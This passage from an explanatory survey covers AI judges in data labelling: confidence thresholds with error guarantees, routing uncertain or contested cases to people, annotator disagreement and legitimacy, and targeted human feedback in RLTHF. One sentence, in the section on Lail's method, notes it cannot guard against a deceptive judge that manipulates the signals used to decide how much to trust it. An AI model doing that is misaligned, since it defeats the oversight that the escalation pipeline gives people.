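Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent verdicts that each have probability $R$ of being wrong. The bound is the highest true error rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is at least $\delta$. A threshold passes if its bound is no higher than $\alpha$. A threshold whose true error rate is above $\alpha$ can pass only if the calibration set contains unusually few errors, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

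That covers one threshold, but the developer wants to try many and keep the lowest that passes. Trying fifty would ordinarily give a bad threshold fifty chances to pass by luck. The procedure avoids this by testing in a fixed order, from the highest threshold down, and stopping at the first failure. If the first threshold whose true error rate is too high fails its test, the procedure stops, and every threshold it has passed is sound. The procedure can therefore end on a bad threshold only if that first one passes, which has a probability of at most $\delta$.

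Suppose the error target is 10% and $\delta$ is 0.1. As the threshold falls, the judge keeps more of the calibration cases and makes more errors.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Raw error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% | passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | passes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% | fails |

The pipeline uses a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85, the judge makes 27 errors in 300 accepted cases, which is below the target rate, but a judge with a true error rate of 11% could easily make that few. The test therefore allows at most 22 errors in 300 accepted cases, or 7.3%.

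The table also shows how the guarantee differs from a cost rule. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 100 accepted cases and nine errors, and lowering it again to 0.85 adds another 100 cases and 15 errors. The cases nearest the threshold are much less reliable than the average. Under a cost rule, each of those cases is reviewed if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review. The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted cases, so the easy ones can offset the errors near the threshold.

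Stricter error targets need more labelled cases. Even if the judge makes no errors, the test needs 22 accepted calibration cases to support a 10% target and 230 to support a 1% target. An agent that could delete a database needs a target far below 1%, and few developers will collect the tens of thousands of labelled actions needed to support it.

A poor confidence signal mainly reduces coverage. If a cluster of confident errors makes an early threshold fail, the procedure stops there, even if lower thresholds would have passed. Jin and colleagues found ranges where human agreement did not rise with confidence, which would have this effect.

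### Several judges in a row

*Trust or Escalate* extends the test to a cascade, a series of judges that runs from cheap to expensive. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo also falls below its threshold. If all three fall short, the case gets no verdict, and only these cases would need a person.

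The developer sets a separate threshold for each judge, using the whole calibration set for the first judge, the cases that the first declined for the second, and so on. Each test uses $\delta$ divided by the number of judges, so with three judges and $\delta = 0.1$, each test uses about 0.033. The chance that any of the three thresholds gives an error rate above the target is then at most 0.1. The error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if each is below the target, the average is too.

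The researchers tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of online posts, with several human labels per pair. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 500 cases for calibration, and counted how often agreement on the remaining cases reached a 90% target.

| Method on TL;DR, 90% target | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every case | 100% | 0% |
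| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold with a raw error rate under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper-bound test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row shows why the upper bound matters. Picking the threshold by the raw error rate gains two points of coverage but misses the target about half the time. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% guaranteed by a $\delta$ of 0.1.

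On Chatbot Arena, which has one human label per comparison, the cascade reached over 80% agreement while covering 79.1% of cases. GPT-4-turbo reached about 78% when it judged every case. The cheap models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, decided 88.1% of the accepted cases. Raising the target agreement to 85% reduced coverage to 63.2%.

Whether the pipeline saves money depends on how it measures confidence. With five simulated annotators per judge, the cascade at the 85% target cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4-turbo once on every case. With one prompt per judge, it cost about two-thirds as much as the GPT-4-turbo run and still covered 60.9% of cases.

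Newer judges should cover more cases, but even a pipeline that meets its target leaves people a lot of work and accepts many wrong labels. With the TL;DR figures, people would have to judge 44,300 of every 100,000 comparisons. Of the 55,700 labels accepted from the AI judge, up to 5,570 could disagree with the human majority while the pipeline still met its target.

### A weaker promise with higher coverage

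Later methods try to accept more cases for the same target. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces both the signal and the test. For the signal, it averages the probabilities the judge gives the same response in both orders. If the judge gives a response 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, the average is 0.60, and the case looks uncertain. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average, which is highest at an even split and zero when one response is certain to win.

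The new test keeps a running total over the accepted calibration cases. With a 10% target, each correct verdict subtracts 0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9, so the total stays at zero if exactly 10% are wrong. In general, where $S_i$ is 1 if the threshold accepts case $i$ and $E_i$ is 1 if the verdict is wrong, a threshold passes if

$$\sum_{i} S_i\,(E_i - \alpha) \;\le\; -1$$

The −1 is a margin for the next, unseen case, which can add at most 0.9. The pipeline uses the most permissive threshold that passes, even if a stricter one fails.

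The threshold of 0.85 in the worked example passes this test. The 27 errors add 24.3 and the 273 correct verdicts subtract 27.3, for a total of −3. With 300 accepted cases, SCOPE allows up to 29 errors, while the upper-bound test allows up to 22.

SCOPE can be more lenient than *Trust or Escalate* because its guarantee is weaker. *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that a developer's calibration set gives a threshold that is too loose. SCOPE aims to keep the error rate at or below the target on average across all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the one set the developer does draw may still give a threshold that is too loose. When Badshah and colleagues applied SCOPE to Skywork-Critic, a specialised judge, on the MT-Bench benchmark of chatbot responses, the error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the results were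 spread evenly around that average, nearly half the runs had error rates above 10%.

The proof of the average promise also has a gap. It treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, but the procedure fits the threshold to the calibration cases alone. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of cases at every level of confidence. The ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right with probability $0.88^{10}$, about 28%. In that case the total reaches −1, and the rule accepts at least those ten cases. The verdicts it accepts in future will be wrong 12% of the time, so the average is above the 10% target.

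This failure can occur only when the signal barely predicts errors, and it didn't appear in the experiments. On three benchmarks, with four open-weight judges and a 10% error target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for a small Qwen model on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a larger one on RewardBench, where the larger model's error rate was only about 12% before it declined any cases. On the difficult pairs of JudgeBench, two Qwen models covered 2.3% and 11.4%, so a pipeline can meet the target there only by sending nearly all pairs to people.

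Badshah and colleagues also compared SCOPE with *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench at a 10% target. Depending on the judge, SCOPE covered 25% to 54% of cases, and *Trust or Escalate* covered 17% to 23%. The comparison favours SCOPE because their version of *Trust or Escalate* counted the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, which made its confidence scores much coarser. *Trust or Escalate* also has a stronger guarantee, so SCOPE's extra coverage comes partly from a better signal and partly from accepting more risk on each run.

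### Looking something up before calling a person

An AI judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore adds a web search before human review. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the pipeline searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. The new verdict stands if its uncertainty is within a second threshold. The method marks the remaining cases for human review, though the experiments included no reviewers.

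The search can greatly reduce the number of cases left for people. With a 20% error target, Qwen3-8B handled 7% of cases without a person when judging from memory and 82% with the search on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B went from 40% to 85%. In 14% to 29% of cases, however, the judge became less certain after reading the results.

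A 20% error target is lenient, however. At a 5% target, no combination of judge, dataset and answering model covered more than 21% of cases, and many covered none.

This guarantee has a weakness similar to SCOPE's. The proof covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the method searches up to a million pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues also describe a much stricter corrected version, which divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. In the main experiments, the uncorrected version kept the average error rate at or below the target in all 32 combinations. But the average doesn't show how many individual runs exceeded the target, which is what a guarantee with 95% confidence is meant to limit.

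The results also depend on what counts as an error. To decide whether the judge was right, the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, compare each answer with a reference answer. When they required an exact match in wording instead, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero. Exact matching marks a correct answer as wrong if it uses different words, so the same judge appeared to make many more errors on the same answers.

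### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees concern the average over accepted cases. Suppose a pipeline accepts 9,500 everyday comparisons, of which 7% are wrong, and 500 medical ones, of which 60% are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.65%, so the pipeline meets a 10% target while most of its medical verdicts are wrong. The developer can test a threshold for each subject separately, but each subject then needs its own calibration set, and the developer has to identify medicine as a separate subject beforehand.

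They also require new cases to resemble the calibration set. In *Trust or Escalate*, the researchers calibrated the method on Chatbot Arena responses from some models and tested it on responses from others. Despite this mild change, it still met its target in more than 90% of runs. At the 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% without the change.

The guarantee failed under a larger change. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on RewardBench and tested it on the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the error rate was between 14.9% and 20.3%, against a target of 10%. When they calibrated on either of the harder benchmarks and tested on RewardBench, the threshold was too strict, and the error rate was between 3.5% and 6.7%. This test and the previous one used different methods, but the size of the change more likely explains their different results. New kinds of question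 change the judge's task more than new models answering the same kind of question do.

The pipeline's metrics don't show when this happens. The judge's confidence can stay high on the new cases, so coverage looks normal, and the calibration set still shows an error rate below the target. A developer can detect the problem only by collecting new human labels on accepted cases. If the pipeline's labels are used to train a model, the pipeline partly causes the change. The model learns to produce what the judge prefers, so its later responses differ from those in the calibration set.

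Finally, the guarantee covers agreement with a human label, not correctness. In one example from *Trust or Escalate*, two responses answer a question about who "Nicola Tesla" was. One is "A great electrical engineer". The other is longer, but wrongly calls Tesla "she" and credits her with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B was confident that the longer response was better, and every human annotator agreed, so this counts as a success under the guarantee. In another example, Mistral-7B's verdict on a pair of summaries also counts as a success because it matched the majority, though only 60% of the annotators had chosen that summary.

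Random mistakes in the human labels do less damage. Badshah and colleagues flipped some of the calibration labels at random and measured the results against the original labels. The apparent errors this created made SCOPE more cautious. With 5% of labels flipped, a small Qwen judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 25% to 6%, and its true error rate fell too. With 20% flipped, the pipeline accepted almost nothing.

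Mistakes that the judge and the labellers share have the opposite effect. If both prefer long, confident answers, the judge's wrong verdicts match the labels in the calibration set, so the measured error rate falls and the test allows a lower threshold. The pipeline then sends fewer cases to people.

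## What should happen to cases on which people disagree?

An AI judge may be uncertain because it lacks information about how people would answer, or because people would disagree. More human labels supply the missing information but don't resolve the disagreement.

Two items from ChaosNLI, a dataset for studying disagreement, show the difference between a split that persists when more people label an item and one that mostly disappears. Annotators read a description and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one item, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman on a bench wears headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Both items originally had five labels, three for "definitely correct" and two for "neither". Nie, Zhou and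 Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each. The parachute item split 50 to 50, but 93 of 100 people chose "neither" for the headphones item.

Statisticians call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from real variation aleatoric. With five labels, nobody could tell how much of each caused the two splits. The new labels removed nearly all the epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty that remained was large for the parachute and small for the headphones.

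### One score for two kinds of uncertainty

Many pipelines, like SCOPE, rank cases by the entropy of the estimated answers:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

When there are two possible answers, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. The parachute item had an entropy of 0.97 bits after five labels and 1 bit after 100. A pipeline that escalates the items with the highest entropy would keep sending this one to people, although another label would add almost no information.

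Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two kinds by tracking how much evidence stands behind each estimate. The AI judge predicts how a pool of annotators would divide. A small statistical model gives that prediction a weight, called trust, which it measures in labels. A trust of 4 means that the prediction counts for as much as four human labels. If $\hat{q}_j$ is the predicted share for answer $j$, $\lambda$ the trust, $c_j$ the number of people who have already given that answer and $n$ the number of labels in hand, the estimated share is

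$$m_j = \frac{\lambda \hat{q}_j + c_j}{\lambda + n}$$

The entropy of this estimate is the sum of two parts:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

Here $p$ is the pool's true division of opinion, which nobody observes. $\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$ is the expected disagreement in the pool under the model. $I$ is the judge's uncertainty about $p$, measured by how much one more label is expected to reveal about it.

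Suppose people must decide whether three posts are hateful or merely offensive, and the judge's prediction has a trust of 4 on each.

| Post | Predicted split | Labels in hand | Entropy | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | none | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B | 50/50 | 48 hateful, 48 offensive | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| C | 75/25 | none | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

A and B have equal entropy, and C has the lowest. But one more "hateful" label would raise the estimate from 50% to 60% for A, and only from 50% to 50.5% for B. If the aim is to learn what people think, the next label should go to A or C.

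Lail uses labels that people have already supplied to estimate how much to trust the judge. The estimate draws on features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles others that people have labelled. This requires no changes to the judge and no further calls to it.

### Dice with known odds

Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice because their true division of outcomes was known exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The descriptions ranged from no information to strong information about the die's bias. Up to ten actual rolls then served as the human labels, with the die's randomness representing disagreement among people. Lail measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true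 shares, which ranges from 0 to 2.

The model separated the two parts fairly well. Its estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true randomness. Its estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. However, plain entropy also correlated at 0.57 with the error, because this judge predicted equal shares when it had no information. The fitted model was also given each die's level of description, out of four, which a real pipeline would lack.

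The judge's stated confidence was a much worse guide.

| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident where it had no information, and it gave a confidence of 14.8 where its predictions were almost exact. Without any hint of bias, it may have assumed the die was fair and predicted a fair die's behavior with high confidence. Rewording the prompt didn't expose the problem either, because results from the three versions agreed most closely, to the fourth decimal place, on the dice about which the judge had no information.

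### Real disagreement, and an old rule of thumb

Lail then turned to the 3,113 ChaosNLI items on which the original five annotators had split three to two. These items are a good test because such a narrow majority is often unreliable. Nie and colleagues found that the majority of 100 annotators differed from the majority of the original five on 25% of such items in one source dataset and 32% in the other.

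GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how the 100 annotators had split on each item, with an average error of 0.458. Two random halves of the annotators differ by only 0.158, so differences between annotators don't explain most of the judge's error. Yet its stated confidence averaged 90.3. Lail initially gave each item between zero and ten human labels, then used each rule to choose 10% of the items for more. Lail measured how much error the added labels removed, using the labels from a held-out half of the annotators as the truth.

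| Rule for choosing 311 items | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance ($I$) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels in hand | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. But picking the items with the fewest labels did almost as well (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1) and requires neither a statistical model nor a judge.

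The evidence for the lead over entropy is also weaker than it looks. Lail's planned main comparison used the expected value of one more label, and its advantage of 4.5 had an interval from −2.2 to 9.4, which includes zero. The result for ignorance was exploratory, and ignorance was one of several rules tried. Its lead grew when the rules could choose 20% of the items, but the results at smaller budgets were inconclusive.

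The method tied with label-counting because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item. The fitted trust was therefore nearly the same throughout, at about five labels, and ignorance depended mostly on how many labels an item already had. Lail acknowledges that the experiment thus tested only the label-counting half of the method on real data. The experiment also used only one judge and one prompt design, and the intervals do not apply to new items. The method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals used to decide how much to trust it.

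Routing poses a further difficulty because new cases usually arrive with no human labels, so label counts can't rank them. If trust is also equal, ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by entropy. The experiment supports a rule for deciding which partly labelled items should get more labels, but not yet one for deciding which new cases a person should see.

### When no label will reduce the error

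Lail advises escalating the cases the judge is ignorant about, not those on which annotators disagree. This is a sound way to spend a labelling budget. If error is measured by how well the judge predicts the split in annotators' labels, a judge that correctly predicts a 50–50 split has made no mistake, so a person has nothing to add. But a platform still has to decide whether to leave a contested post up or take it down, and if the case doesn't go to a person, the AI judge decides.

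Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, draw the opposite conclusion from a study of hate speech. They want pipelines to flag posts on which people are likely to disagree for human review, rather than leave them to "silent automated decisions". Their reason is that the label is a value judgement, since the line between offensive and hateful depends on the reader's threshold for harm.

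A broader version of the argument concerns political authority. According to *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), the MINT research group's summary of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, the main alignment methods, including RLHF and constitutional AI, don't sufficiently justify morally controversial outputs or make them politically legitimate. Predicting public opinion more accurately wouldn't meet this objection, just as conducting an accurate poll doesn't give a pollster the right to govern.

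Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, add that suppressing relevant disagreement is a fault in the process, whatever the outcome. They think making assumptions explicit and having to defend them is valuable even if the final system behaves the same. They also argue that the team that collects labels rarely sees how its choices affect the finished model, so it can't wait for bad results before changing how it treats dissent.

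These arguments show that someone with authority should settle contested questions, but not that a person must look at every contested case. A hurried contractor may have no more authority than the AI judge to decide where offence becomes hatred.

### Splits that the judge doesn't report

A pipeline has to detect that a case is contested before anyone can decide it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of preference labels and found that annotators had diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the divergence came from taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from vague prompts, such as "pretend you are a postgresql server", which could call for a description or a command prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the divergent pairs in the first set and 24% in the second.

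When annotators disagreed about which of two responses was better, reward models still scored the two about as far apart as when annotators agreed. AI judges also tended to name a clear winner. This penalised models that asked for clarification of a vague request or refused an unsafe one, even when some annotators preferred that response.

In the hate-speech study, Muhumuza and colleagues trained small language models on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts with three labels each. The model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 on the posts it got wrong at the boundary between hateful and offensive. A pipeline that sent posts to humans only when confidence was below 0.6 would have accepted many of those wrong labels. A model with a separate output for each annotator had an average confidence of 0.495 on its errors at that boundary, so the pipeline would have sent more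 of that model's errors to humans.

Using several AI judges may not help identify the cases on which people disagree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do, including on hate speech and political affiliation, where human disagreement is informative. This is a reason not to treat a unanimous panel of models as evidence that people would be unanimous. The surest way to find contested subjects is to have several people label the same sample of cases.

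### One reviewer or a majority

Suppose 60% of a pool of reviewers would call a post hateful and 40% would call it merely offensive. If the pipeline sends it to one reviewer at random, the minority view prevails 40% of the time. If two identical posts go to separate reviewers, they get different labels 48% of the time. In moderation, this means one user's post can be removed while another user's identical post stays up, only because different people reviewed them.

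Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare an annotator's freedom in choosing between replies to a judge's discretion in court. In one of their examples, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. An annotator who values accuracy may prefer one reply, while an annotator who wants to calm the user or refer them to a doctor may prefer another. A court would have to explain how it weighed such principles, and others could review its reasoning before a precedent spread. An annotator records only a choice of A or B, without a reason, and a model trained on that choice can repeat it across millions of conversations.

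To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply 21 written principles to pairs of responses in two safety datasets. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. When the relevant principles all favoured the same response, the human label still favoured the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Some of these disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes, since no person checked what the principles required in each case, but a single verdict is still an unreliable guide to what a written policy means.

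A majority vote makes the outcome more predictable. A panel of three drawn from the same 60–40 pool gives the minority answer 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 gives it about 2%. The larger panel is more consistent because the views of 40% of people almost never affect the result.

Any yes-or-no decision on a contested case goes against somebody, which matters more when the same people lose each time. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that members of the group a statement targets often disagree with the majority of annotators. If they make up a tenth of the pool, they can be outvoted every time on the posts that affect them most, and collecting more labels only makes that outcome more certain. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that majority labels typically favour a Western, white and male perspective. Measuring a model's accuracy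 against those labels can't reveal this bias, because a model that reproduces it scores well.

Majority votes from small panels can also produce a set of labels that doesn't follow any one annotator's standard. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two posts with similar content, only one of which the majority labeled hate speech, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

Disagreements deserve less respect when they come from noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes differences in belief from noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, which developers can fix. Muhumuza and colleagues had only three labels per post, so they couldn't rule out noise. But they found that 58% of pairs of annotators who disagreed at the boundary had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, and some had highlighted exactly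 the same words. Those annotators had apparently read the post the same way but disagreed about where the boundary was.

### Keeping the distribution

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, a developer can record how the votes split instead of choosing a winner. A pair with a 60–40 split then enters the training data as 0.6, much as Constitutional AI used its judge's probabilities.

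The evidence for training models on annotators' disagreement is mixed. In Muhumuza and colleagues' hate-speech study, training on label shares left accuracy on split posts at 58%, the same as training on majority labels, and separate outputs for each annotator lowered it to 55%. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that keeping annotators separate matched or beat simpler models on seven subjective tasks and gave uncertainty estimates that followed human disagreement more closely. The drop in the later hate-speech study is weak evidence against keeping annotators separate. The study averaged the separate outputs to get a verdict, which can hide minority views again, and scoring a split post as right or wrong gives a model no credit for predicting the split.

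Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one score. These models were better than standard reward models at distinguishing response pairs on which people disagreed from those on which they agreed, raising the AUROC by 0.16. A pipeline could therefore use the range to find contested cases.

Distributions of answers suit training and evaluation better than moderation, where a post is either removed or left up. They also don't settle who designs the process. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes pluralism in outputs from pluralism in procedure, which means a say over the categories, the method of combining answers and the route of appeal. A developer can record every annotator's answer faithfully after deciding alone that the options are "hateful" and "offensive".

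### Panels and written policy

When a case needs a single decision, a panel can discuss it and give reasons, which a vote count doesn't provide. The developer then has to choose the panel's members. Muhumuza and colleagues want annotators to come from the communities that posts target, but note that this work exposes them to repeated abuse. The researchers ask for at least proper pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

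Panels may also be easier for users to accept. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed US Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them. Users rated expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of fellow users. But whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it, so a panel is unlikely to satisfy the losing side of a contested case. Users' approval also doesn't establish who ought to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises theorists for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, or with accuracy and efficiency.

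Convening a panel for each case is usually too expensive and often unnecessary. If a thousand posts raise the question of whether a reclaimed slur counts as hateful, people can decide it once and write the answer into the policy. *LLM Performance Predictors* uses a flag to send such gaps in the policy to the people who update it, and cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a similar division with people rating word similarity and the toxicity of comments. Where individual raters were unsure, the researchers added context, such as surrounding text. Where raters were sure but disagreed, a new group discussed the item and wrote guidelines. Among the 10% of comments with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. For word pairs, the reduction was 22.2%. Giving context on every item increased disagreement by 2%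 for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, perhaps because people who understood a case better saw more clearly that they differed.

An 11% reduction leaves most of the disagreement, so discussion alone won't produce a shared view of toxicity. Somebody still has to choose a rule, and many reviewers will think it is wrong. Once the rule is public, though, the AI judge can apply it to later cases, and reviewers can check the verdicts against it. This removes much of the conflict between Lail and the defenders of human review, because people can label the cases where the judge lacks the necessary information, while recurring disagreements go to those responsible for the policy.

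Even with a written rule, cases will arise that its drafters didn't foresee. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore calls for appeals with published deadlines, reasons that refer to the rule, and a public register of outcomes and resulting amendments. The provider shouldn't be able to choose which appeals the reviewers hear, and the reviewers need access to the full record. Such an appeal can bring a contested case to a person even when the AI judge was 99% confident.

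## Does sending only the hard cases to people train better models?

Unlike a reviewer's verdict in moderation, which decides what happens to a post, a single training label has very little effect, so human labelling is worth paying for only if it improves the finished model. Xu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, designed RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) to get most of that improvement while having people label only a small share of the data. The pipeline sends them the pairs that the AI judge has probably got wrong.

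### How RLTHF picks pairs

GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, using a short description of the task and a list of criteria. The pipeline then ranks the pairs by margin, the gap between the scores that a reward model trained on those labels gives the two responses:

$$\Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$$

If GPT-4o chose a response that scores 4 over one that scores 1, the margin is 3, and if it chose the lower-scoring response, the margin is −3. The reward model learns the patterns common to most labels, so a negative margin means that a label goes against those patterns. A margin near zero usually means that neither response has features the reward model learned to reward.

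The pipeline looks for two bends in the curve of ranked margins. GPT-4o's labels are mostly right above the upper bend, called the elbow, and least reliable below the lower bend, called the knee. People start labelling where the margin is the negative of the elbow's, so if the elbow is at 3, they start at −3. The pipeline reverses the labels of pairs below −3 without human review, on the assumption that GPT-4o got them wrong.

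The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels that seem safe. Each human label appears four times in the training data, because otherwise the far more numerous AI labels would outweigh it. The pipeline leaves out AI-labelled pairs near the knee, with a wide safety gap in early rounds and a narrow one later. The new reward model produces new margins, so people see different pairs in the next round.

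Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of the quarter in each round. Over six rounds, people labelled 6% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labelled all the pairs.

### The results

Reward models trained on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 training pairs, reached 74.7% accuracy on separate test pairs with GPT-4o's labels and 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the training pairs. On the TL;DR summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%.

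The researchers also used the labels to train a small language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
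| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF's win rate was higher than that of full human labelling by 2.4 points on one dataset and 2.1 on the other. Each win rate is based on about 4,000 test prompts, giving a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these leads are suggestive but not firm. When the much weaker GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels on TL;DR, RLTHF's win rate was still 62.4%.

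### What counted as a human label

Xu and colleagues took the human labels for these experiments from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they altered many of them. According to an appendix, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, so that every "human" label matched it. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

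The researchers altered the labels because both datasets contain many labelling mistakes. These tend to be among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, so the pipeline would have selected many of them and spread them. Models trained on the altered labels also did better than models trained on the originals, with win rates of 55.7% compared with 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% compared with 59.4% on TL;DR.

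But the 89.6% accuracy is agreement with the altered labels, so it measures how well one reward model reproduced another's labels. That is easier than predicting people's labels, which include mistakes and real disagreement. The 6% figure also leaves out the human labels that the researchers needed on every pair to build the reward model that cleaned the data. A developer who starts with unlabelled data would have only the labellers' raw answers.

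The claim that RLTHF beats full human labelling needs the same caution. The table's row for human labels on all pairs uses the altered labels, and RLTHF learned from a sample of them. Xu and colleagues credit RLTHF's lead to leaving noisy pairs out of the reward model's training, which is plausible. If they are right, the experiment shows that careful filtering can help more than extra labels, but not that human labels on 6% of the pairs, all of them hard, can match human labels on every pair.

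### Choosing pairs is only part of the method

Xu and colleagues report that each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much in RLTHF as in the random baseline on HH-RLHF, and about five times as much on TL;DR. Some of that gap arises because random selection catches few of the AI's errors. If GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, correctly relabeling a random 6% of the dataset fixes only 1.5% of it.

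The comparison also favours RLTHF in another way. As described, the random baseline just mixed human labels in with GPT-4o's. It didn't repeat the human labels or drop doubtful AI ones. A separate experiment switched both steps off in RLTHF itself, with these accuracies after five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
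| Targeted human labels, no repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without the filter and the repetition of human labels, targeting hard cases gained about one point, hardly more than using no human labels at all. The filter probably matters more than the repetition. When the researchers kept the filter but counted each human label only once, the gains were smaller than with repetition in the early rounds but larger in the later ones.

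No experiment has repeated and filtered randomly chosen human labels in the same way, so nobody can tell how much of the 13-point gain on HH-RLHF comes from sending people the hard pairs.

### Why uncertain pairs can be poor teachers

Active learning means choosing which examples to label so that a model learns faster. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried it on the same collection of TL;DR comparisons, with the original human labels. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total.

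In one study, none of three ways of choosing which comparisons to send to people was significantly better than choosing at random. The first chose the comparison on which the reward model was closest to 50–50. The second trained an ensemble of reward models and chose the comparison on which their predictions varied most. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and chose the comparison containing the summary that this member scored highest.

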